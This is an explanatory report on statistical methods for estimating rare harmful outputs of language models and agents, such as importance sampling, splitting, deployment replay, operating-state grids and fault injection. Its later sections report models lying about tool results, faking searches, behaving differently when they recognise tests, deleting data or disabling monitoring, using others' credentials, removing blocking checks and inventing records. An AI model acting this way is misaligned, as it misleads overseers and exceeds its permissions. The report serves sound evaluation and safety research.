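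Suppose the tested model gives one particular harmful answer one time in a million, and the sampling model gives it one time in ten. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.00001. A sample of 1,000 answers contains about 100 harmful ones, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Its relative error is about 10%, and plain sampling would need 100 million answers to match that.

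The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average. An answer x turns up in the sample with probability Q(x) and then counts as P(x)/Q(x), so on average it contributes Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = P(x). Adding up P(x) over all harmful answers gives the tested model's failure rate. This holds only if the sampling model has some chance of giving every harmful answer that the tested model could give.

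An estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong in almost every test. Suppose the tested model also gives a second kind of harmful answer, three times in a million, so its true failure rate is four in a million. The sampling model gives this second kind only once in 100,000 answers. In 99% of tests with 1,000 answers, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about one in a million. In the other 1%, it appears with a weight of 0.3, and the estimate is about 75 times the true rate. Five repeated tests would probably give similar results, each about a quarter of the true rate.

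Drawing a tenth of the answers from the tested model ensures that the sample can include every kind of failure and limits every weight to at most 10. But it would hardly help in this example, because the weight of 0.3 is already far below that limit and the second kind of answer would still appear only about once in 100,000 answers.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced this problem for language models. They asked how often a small model would choose a particular token after random input, such as a string of Python code. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and measuring them took about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and kind of input. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

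Their importance sampling favoured inputs that made the target token more likely. A second approach used the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes from an input. It split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate of the two. But Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second approach because it could lead to new ways of making rare failures less likely. They argue that importance sampling essentially leads back to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. Importance sampling will also probably give an estimate of zero if the search finds no such input.

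### Harmful answers from safety-trained models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues studied a more realistic case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful queries, without trying to trick the models into answering. They first recorded one answer per query, with the model always choosing its most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each query.

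| Model | Queries with a harmful first answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to grader error. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to give one to 63% of the queries.

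For importance sampling, Angell and colleagues drew answers from less safe versions of each model. A less safe version produces more failures, but the weights become very uneven if its answers differ too much from the tested model's. They therefore used a tenth of the queries to choose the version that best balanced the two. With 1,000 answers per query, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Across this test and two others, on flattery and invented facts, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

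This comparison can't confirm the very small estimates. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 plain samples contain about ten failures, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out queries with no failures in the plain samples. Their estimates go as low as 5 in a trillion, but nobody has checked estimates that small.

Harmless rewording of a query often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. Another AI model wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries. For one query about spreading hostility to foreigners, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million in the original wording to 19% in the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings quickly produced harmful answers. A tester who precisely measures the risk of a single wording may therefore learn little about how the model will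 respond to real users.

Estimates for many queries are more useful. If F is the share of test queries whose risk is at or below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the limit is

*1 − Fⁿ*

For example, if 1% of test queries have more than a 10% chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries has that much risk. Angell and colleagues made such forecasts from 30% of the reworded queries, and the forecasts matched the results on the other 70% well. However, the split was random, so most original queries probably had rewordings in both parts. Queries on new subjects would be a harder test. The formula also can't forecast risks above the highest one in the test. Those forecasts require extrapolation ("Forecasting from a small evaluation to full deployment").

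### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

A one-in-a-million failure may be the last in a chain of events that are each fairly likely once the previous one has happened. If six such events each have a 10% chance, the chance of the whole chain is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. *Splitting* estimates the chance of each step separately. For an agent that might delete a customer's database, the tester could first measure how often it logs in to the live system instead of the test copy. The tester then restarts many runs from those logins and measures how often the agent goes on to the next step.

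In the ideal case, 5,400 runs per step give the product of the six estimates a relative error of about 10%, so about 32,000 partial runs replace 100 million complete ones. In practice, many restarted runs begin from the same few moments, so they provide less information than independent runs. Splitting also doesn't help with failures that skip the steps. If the agent sometimes deletes the live database with a single mistyped command, the tester will find this no sooner than with plain sampling.

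Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the problem that Wu and Hilton had posed. They measured progress towards the failure by how far the target token's score was behind the highest score of any other token. Their method starts with a large set of activations and repeats four steps:

1. Set a level that only some of the activations reach, and record what share do.
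2. Discard the rest and copy those that reached it.
3. Move each copy slightly at random, keeping only moves that stay above the level and are plausible under a curve fitted to ordinary activations.
4. Set a higher level and repeat until the target token has the highest score.

Multiplying the recorded shares gives the estimated probability. This estimate is correct on average only if the fitted curve describes the real activations. The extreme activations that the method reaches may also not correspond to any possible text. The method has been tried only on models with one to four layers and on single-token failures, so the results may not apply to modern systems.

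In these tests, importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Recombining activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. Wu and Hilton ranked importance sampling first, using estimates they had adjusted with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester who doesn't know the failure rate can't make that adjustment.

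### Scoring estimates of rare probabilities

To compare methods, researchers need a score for how wrong an estimate is. Squared error is unsuitable because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event has an almost perfect score. Wu and Hilton used *Itakura–Saito loss*, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

*loss = r − ln r − 1*

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so a single zero estimate makes a method's average loss meaningless.

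Parulekar and Liu propose a more general score, *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

*loss = q^(α−2) × ∫ |t − q| × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken between p and q*

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. The penalties are about equal when α is 1.5. When α is 2 and ε is zero, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The table shows the loss when ε is a thousandth of the true probability.

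| Estimate | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Zero | 59 | 990 |

Both versions are *proper* scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest estimate.

The best method depended on α. With α at 1.5, splitting did better than recombining activations on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. With α at 2, recombining activations did best because its estimates tend to be too high. A company deciding whether to release an agent may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate, while one deciding which of many faults to repair first needs a method with little bias. Either company should choose α before comparing methods, so that it can't pick the value that favours the method it already likes.

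### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Weighted Ensemble sampling is a form of splitting first developed for simulating molecules. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to text. The tested model writes many answers at once and pauses at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the method groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, so that every group has about the same number. Each group keeps its total weight, which its members share equally.

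For example, suppose 1,000 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look dangerous. After regrouping, copies of those ten fill 500 places, and each copy has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. If 50 of these copies end in failure and no other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%. The tested model writes all the text, so the estimate requires no correction for a different sampling model. The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the answers, although poor grouping makes it less precise.

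Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories. After one opening, the model wrote a toxic continuation about 1.24 times in 100,000. The table compares repeated runs of 14,336 samples each. Efficiency is the number of plain samples equivalent to one sample from a given method, and the same formula gives the figures for plain and importance sampling.

| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Spread between runs | Efficiency |
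|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, best grouping | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by toxicity so far | 1.86 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random grouping | 2.14 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Importance sampling | 1.67 | 3.7 | 0.6 |

The best version grouped answers by the model's activations early on and by toxicity later, but it was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and its spread was larger than the probability itself. The averages don't show which method is most accurate, because each is uncertain by 0.3 or more with 40 runs. The reference value of 1.24 comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million. Importance sampling did worse than plain sampling here, despite its savings in the study by Angell and colleagues, so a saving measured on one task may not carry over to another.

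A test with harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B used only five runs of 1,024 samples each. The average Weighted Ensemble estimates were closer to the reference values than those from importance sampling. But for the two more common kinds of harm, with rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, estimates from plain sampling would have varied about as little. The benefit was clearer for the rarest kind, with a rate of 0.25%.

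Weighted Ensemble samples can also remain useful if the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues collected samples for one toxicity limit and reused them for a lower limit, under which about six times as many stories counted as failures. The Weighted Ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%, while the importance sampling estimate was 58% too low because that method had concentrated on the worst stories. A company that expects to revise its severity scale could therefore use Weighted Ensemble to avoid repeating its tests.

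### Two other approaches

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow their methods from statistical physics. One of their questions is how often a model trained on simple children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They sample from *tilted* versions of the model's output distribution, in which the probability of each text is proportional to

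*e^(−λφ) × its original probability*

where φ is the text's reading difficulty and λ sets the strength of the tilt. A negative λ favours difficult text. To sample from a tilted distribution, they take a finished story, cut it at a random point and let a model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours the wanted difficulty.

A strong tilt produces the rarest stories, and weaker tilts produce stories between those and ordinary ones. Dorman and colleagues combine the stories from all the tilts, using weights that remove the effect of the tilting. Each story shares its beginning with the one before it, so a thousand of them may contain much less information than a thousand independent stories.

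In the forum report *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request by extrapolating from a less safe version of it. They blend the next-token scores of the two versions in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly linearly as the original model's share rises. For example, if blends with 60%, 70% and 80% of the original comply with 10%, 1% and 0.1% of requests, the line predicts a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model.

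Pernice and Aranguri took requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row and tried to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method did this as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. This reduction applies to ranking requests, not to estimating their probabilities. The method also beat a simple version of importance sampling that drew every answer from the less safe model. The line is not guaranteed to stay straight, and the tests covered only one pair of models.

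### Choosing a method and checking the result

| Method | Access the tester needs | Long agent tasks | Typical sign of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities from both models | Untested; weights become very uneven | A few huge weights |
| Splitting on activations | Internal activations | Not possible in its present form | Result depends on the fitted curve |
| Weighted Ensemble | Ability to resume unfinished runs; activations for the best results | Untested; requires saved environments | Runs disagree |
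| Tilted sampling | Ability to rewrite endings | Untested; requires saved environments | Runs with different starting texts disagree |
| Extrapolation from a less safe version | Next-token scores from both models | Untested, but any pass-or-fail test would do | Points curve away from the line |

Outside testers who can use a model only through a company's standard interface often lack the access that most of these methods need. Weighted Ensemble can work without activations if the interface lets testers continue an unfinished answer, but it is less efficient without them.

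None of the studies tested an agent on long tasks. Angell and colleagues give an importance sampling formula for conversations with several turns, but its weight is the product of the ratios for all the turns, which quickly becomes unstable. If the ratio for each token typically varies by 10% in either direction, the weight varies by a factor of about 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000. Splitting avoids such products, but the tester has to save and copy the agent's whole environment, including files and databases. The tester also has to simulate the outside world, because an email sent to a real customer can't be undone.

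For importance sampling, the *effective sample size* shows how much the estimate depends on a few failures:

*effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)*

The effective sample size of 100 equally weighted failures is 100. If one of them weighs as much as the other 99 together, the effective sample size is only about 4. With Weighted Ensemble, 50 failures in one run may all be copies of a single early answer, so the margin of error has to be calculated from several independent runs.

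Neither check reveals a type of failure that every run misses. A tester can partly guard against this by trying the method on a similar but more common failure. If that more common failure happens once in 1,000 runs, 100,000 plain runs are enough to measure its rate to within about 10%.

### Reweighting when the state mix changes

The same weighting works for operating states. A company can test its agent with any mix of states and then weight each run by

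*share of the state in use / share of the state in the test*

Suppose the invented company devotes half its test runs to long tasks. If long tasks make up 5% of use, each long run has a weight of 0.1 and each short run a weight of 1.9. If long tasks grow to 20% of use, the weights become 0.4 and 1.6, and the company can reuse all its old runs. If the company also used importance sampling within each state, it multiplies each run's two weights together.

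The company can also choose the test mix to make the overall estimate as precise as possible. With plain sampling and equal costs per run, the best number of runs in each state is proportional to

*share of use × √(failure rate)*

If long tasks are a hundred times as likely as short ones to end in a deleted database, as in the previous section, this puts about a third of the runs on long tasks when those tasks make up 5% of use, and about 70% when they make up 20%. The company doesn't know the failure rates in advance, but rough estimates from a small first test are enough to choose a sensible split.

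Reweighting assumes that the tasks within each state stay the same. If most of the long test tasks took one hour and customers now submit five-hour ones, the estimate will probably be too low even if the share of long tasks is correct. The company could divide long tasks into narrower ranges of planned length, but each range would then need enough test runs of its own.

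## Testing across operating states before release

A developer can test a new model by replaying recorded conversations from an earlier one. This gives useful estimates of common failures in common operating states, but the recordings include few examples of rare states, so testers have to set those up deliberately.

### Replaying recorded use

OpenAI calls its replay method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

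1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the AI grader's instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
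5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Step 5 tests whether the replay resembles real use, but not whether the graders are accurate, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the later measurement. If a grader flags twice as many replies as it should, both rates double and the forecast still looks accurate.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about the results of a tool. It left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the main results cover ordinary chat, where a failure can usually do less damage than in an agent's work. Each forecast covers only a single reply, but a first attempt at simulating several turns did not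 noticeably improve the estimates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues also checked whether replay predicted if each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common from one model to the next. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test set of challenging prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, for which every model scored zero, so the prompts could not predict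 any change. Without those three cases, replay was correct in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4.

| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
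| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* means using a web browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

Replay's forecast was better than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better, mainly because many rates hardly changed between the two models. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was better for 8. These cases matter most for safety, and assuming no change would always miss them. But before release the developer doesn't know which rates will change, and a predicted jump could be another error like the one for calculator hacking.

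To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations from after its release. Because these prompts came from real use of GPT-5.4, any difference from its true rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, while changes in the prompts alone would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that serves real users, and they say they have since fixed it.

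That is encouraging, but all these models belong to one family and came out within a few months of each other. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new model is allowed to send emails for the first time, no recorded conversations will show how people use that ability.

### Failures too rare for replay

OpenAI says its replays can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million messages a day would produce about 500 examples daily.

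An auditor needs more than one example to find a new kind of failure. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. The calculation assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that the auditor notices anything that appears ten times. The evidence for the auditor's sensitivity comes from a single case. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

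In the invented agent service, replaying 200,000 ordinary tasks would produce an average of 0.13 failures above 100 hours, while replaying 200,000 long tasks would produce between two and three. Oversampling a dangerous state and then reweighting the results can therefore make it practical to observe a severe failure in testing. But the company needs to know which state is dangerous, and it takes four months to record 200,000 long tasks.

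### Agents and simulated tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, but the files, websites and databases those tools act on may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex.

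The simulator was much more convincing when it was given the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. The original run is especially useful for reproducing temporary faults, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real run and one simulated run and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the simulated run half the time. The rate rose from 11.6% without the extra information to 49.5% with all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of only 42.6% in a later test with GPT-6 Astra.

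That later test also graded severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan.

| In 54,218 replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
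| Flags at level 3 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Flags at level 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning shows awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The monitor flagged no level 4 actions. If it missed none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on their rate, which is weak for actions this serious.

Rates from separate replays are hard to compare. In an earlier replay of employees' coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions in about 1 task in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In the later replay that compared it with Astra, the rate was 1 in 740. Between the two replays, OpenAI had extended its list of misbehaviour from 6 kinds to 11, which should have raised the rate, so the tasks or the monitor probably differed too. A comparison of two models on the same tasks is more reliable than either model's rate.

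Smaller simulations can catch common faults quickly. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before customers use the agents. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a setup that lacked the software for reading tool calls. But batches this small can't show that severe failures are rare.

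### Replay with public conversations

Outside evaluators usually can't see a company's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used about 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were surprisingly good for such old data. In Williams and colleagues' version of the comparison, they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

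Sheahan and Carroll found that the errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and multi-step work, such as falsely claiming to have completed a task, than for the other kinds. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contained at most two user messages, so the data include few of the long tasks in which an agent might do the most harm. An outside evaluator can use WildChat to compare chatbots but needs other data to judge agents.

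### When a model recognises a test

A test is itself an operating state. If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave differently than it would in real use.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own runs as real use or a test. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests. The obvious signs of a test were exam-style questions and requests to save an answer under a particular file name. The model may notice fewer tests when it isn't asked to look for them.

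Another measure is how often a model engages in *metagaming*, which means reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replayed ones, and 62% to 76% of runs in two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI found that it became more common while the company was training o3 and later models to be more capable. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such tests.

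Replay hides the test less well when the model is an agent. In the coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replayed runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, although those came from a mix of models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that contradictory tool responses can reveal the simulation. In separate tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of runs. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not strong evidence about the model either way. The problem may be growing, because OpenAI found that the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

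Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of them. If it is equally likely to recognise any task, then

*measured failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − r)*

With r at 9.6%, the measured rate is only about 10% too low. But a model may be more likely to recognise the tasks that would tempt it to misbehave, because testers often build those artificially. If it recognises 90% of the tempting tasks, the measured rate is only 10% of the true rate, even if it rarely recognises other tasks.

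Severe failures are so rare that even a small effect from test recognition could matter. Astra recognised about 5,200 of the 54,218 replayed tasks as tests. If 1% of these would have led to a level 3 action in real use, the true count would be 86 instead of 34, which is more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI compared the models on tasks where neither showed awareness of a test in its reasoning, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. This makes recognition a less likely explanation for the difference, but the comparison leaves out the tasks where recognition could have hidden the most failures, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

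Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI found that models with a lot of metagaming obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model that treats its situation as unreal may also be more reckless, as in the breaches during tests described in "What is known about how failures change with capability, task and conditions". So an analyst can't correct for models recognizing tests just by raising the measured failure rate. Models that did better in OpenAI's tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking models.

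Testers can log signs that the model recognizes it is being tested, as they would any other state variable, and report failure rates with and without the runs that show them. They can also test a state that is common in real use both by replaying real interactions and by constructing the state artificially. If the failure rates differ, results from artificial tests of rarer states are probably distorted too.

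### A grid of operating states

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that existing tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Deliberately testing the model on long tasks could have revealed some of them earlier.

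A systematic way to do this is to list the state variables, choose a few levels for each and test every combination. In an invented example, a company chooses four variables with three levels each:

- planned length: 5 minutes, 1 hour or 5 hours
- permissions: read, edit or delete
- number of agents: 1, 10 or 100
- user: a new customer, an experienced one or another program

Four operating-state variables with three levels each make 3⁴ = 81 combinations, or cells. By the rule of three, showing that the rate of severe failures in one cell is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without such a failure. Testing all 81 cells to this standard takes 2.43 million runs. If each run lasts its planned length, 1,000 copies of the system working in parallel would need about seven months to finish them.

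Even then, some of the bounds would probably be wrong if the system were unsafe. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 in every cell, about four of the 81 cells would have no severe failures in testing, because each has a 5% chance of having none. To be 95% confident in all the bounds at once, the company would need about 74,000 clean runs per cell, or 6 million in total.

*Pairwise testing* is much cheaper. It uses just enough cells to include every combination of levels for any two variables. With four variables at three levels, nine cells are enough:

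| Cell | Planned length | Permissions | Agents | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | read | 1 | new |
| 2 | 5 minutes | edit | 10 | experienced |
| 3 | 5 minutes | delete | 100 | program |
| 4 | 1 hour | read | 10 | program |
| 5 | 1 hour | edit | 100 | new |
| 6 | 1 hour | delete | 1 | experienced |
| 7 | 5 hours | read | 100 | experienced |
| 8 | 5 hours | edit | 1 | program |
| 9 | 5 hours | delete | 10 | new |

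Each of the 54 possible pairs appears exactly once. Running each of the nine cells 30,000 times makes 270,000 runs, which 1,000 copies could complete in just over three weeks. These runs would reveal a fault that occurs whenever an agent has permission to delete files on a five-hour task.

The nine cells would miss a fault that needs five-hour tasks, permission to delete and 100 agents, because the only cell that combines five-hour tasks with permission to delete, cell 9, has 10 agents. The nine cells cover only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three variables. Covering all of them takes at least 27 cells, or 810,000 runs. As a compromise, engineers can add only the few combinations they fear most. For example, adding one cell with five-hour tasks, permission to delete, 100 agents and another program as the user takes 30,000 more runs.

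A grid also can't reveal the effect of a variable that nobody included. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated supply-chain attacks, one sentence in the instructions could make a large difference. According to Astra's system card, the model showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute later published a higher figure, 29.2%, for completed attacks. The state variables should therefore include the exact instructions, even though a company may have hundreds of versions.

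### Injecting faults

Some dangerous states arise because another component fails. In *fault injection*, testers cause such failures on purpose, for example by making a database return an error. Engineers have long done this with hardware and operating systems. Netflix extended it to live services with a set of tools called the Simian Army, and the practice became known as *chaos engineering*. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to language-model agents, using adjustable sets of faults that imitate those in real use.

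Testers can put a program between an agent's model and its tools to change some of the tools' responses. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a program that can also inject faults into calls to the model and messages between agents. Testers specify where a fault occurs, such as in messages from a planning agent to a coding agent. The program marks the fault in the log so that an analyst can trace what happened afterwards.

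Agents seem to cope better with tools that visibly fail than with tools that return bad data. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent setups with twelve kinds of fault and scored each out of 10. Average scores were 8.6 to 10 for faults in running a tool, but 4.2 to 5.2 for faults in data quality. An agent can see from an error message that something is wrong, but if it receives an outdated customer record, it may edit the wrong account without noticing. However, ten tests per fault are far too few to rule out rare failures, because even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

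Even when a fault is visible, an agent can struggle to find another way to complete the task. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) made functions suddenly unavailable but kept each task solvable. The agents struggled to form and carry out backup plans. A larger model may not solve this. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which injects wrong content, delays and badly formatted responses, concludes that scale does not provide fault tolerance.

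To measure how much harm a fault causes, testers need to run the same task with and without it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) uses such matched runs to study faulty messages between agents, including failures that nobody notices at the time. Without the fault-free run, a tester might blame the fault for a mistake the agent would have made anyway.

### Searching for dangerous conditions

Testers can't try every fault at every moment of a five-hour task, so *adaptive stress testing* uses the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Their search program controlled the random events in a simulated encounter between aircraft and looked for likely sequences that ended in a near collision, with two aircraft within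 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The search gives each sequence of events a score, roughly

*score = sum of ln(probability of each event) − penalty for missing the failure*

The penalty gets smaller as the aircraft come closer, which guides the search toward a near collision before it has found one. The sum of logarithms steers it toward more likely sequences. For example, suppose an agent deletes the wrong files after either of two sequences. One needs two independent faults that each have a 1 in 100 chance, which gives a sum of −9.2. The other needs a single fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance, which gives −6.9. The search would rank the single fault higher because it is ten times as likely.

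If a sequence of events always leads to the failure, its probability is a lower bound on the failure rate, provided the assumed event probabilities are right. It gives no upper bound, since the search may have missed other sequences that lead to the failure.

Testers have begun to use related methods on language-model agents. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) concentrates a limited number of test runs where failures with serious consequences are expected, instead of dividing them equally. *ProbeAgent* (2026) uses explanations of an agent's earlier failures to construct new tasks that might reveal related failures. OpenAI gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to change tasks and environments, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing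 records to replace lost ones.

OpenAI's auditors show that these failures are possible, but OpenAI gives no estimate of how often the necessary conditions occur in real use. Engineers can use flight records to estimate the probabilities of events in an aircraft simulation. Nobody has a comparable record of what users ask agents to do, though a company could use its own logs to estimate how often some events occur, such as tool faults.

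### Using the results in tail estimates

Failures from an adaptive search shouldn't go directly into a tail estimate. The search keeps going until it finds something bad, so the share of severe failures among its results depends on how well it searches. But the company can use the search to identify a dangerous state, then run a new random sample of tasks in that state and fit the tail to all the failures in the sample, including mild ones.

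For an injected fault, the company also needs to know how often the fault occurs in use:

*severe failures due to the fault = tasks × chance of the fault × chance of a severe failure given the fault*

Suppose 1 in 500 long tasks in the invented agent service receives outdated customer data, which is 100 tasks a month. The company injects this fault into 2,000 test tasks, and 8 of them (0.4%) end in a failure above 100 hours. It can therefore expect outdated data to lead to 0.4 such failures a month, well over half of the 0.64 it expects from all long tasks. Because the test produced only 8 of these failures, the 95% range is wide, about 0.17 to 0.79 a month. Without injecting the fault, the company would have to run about a million long tasks to encounter it 2,000 times.

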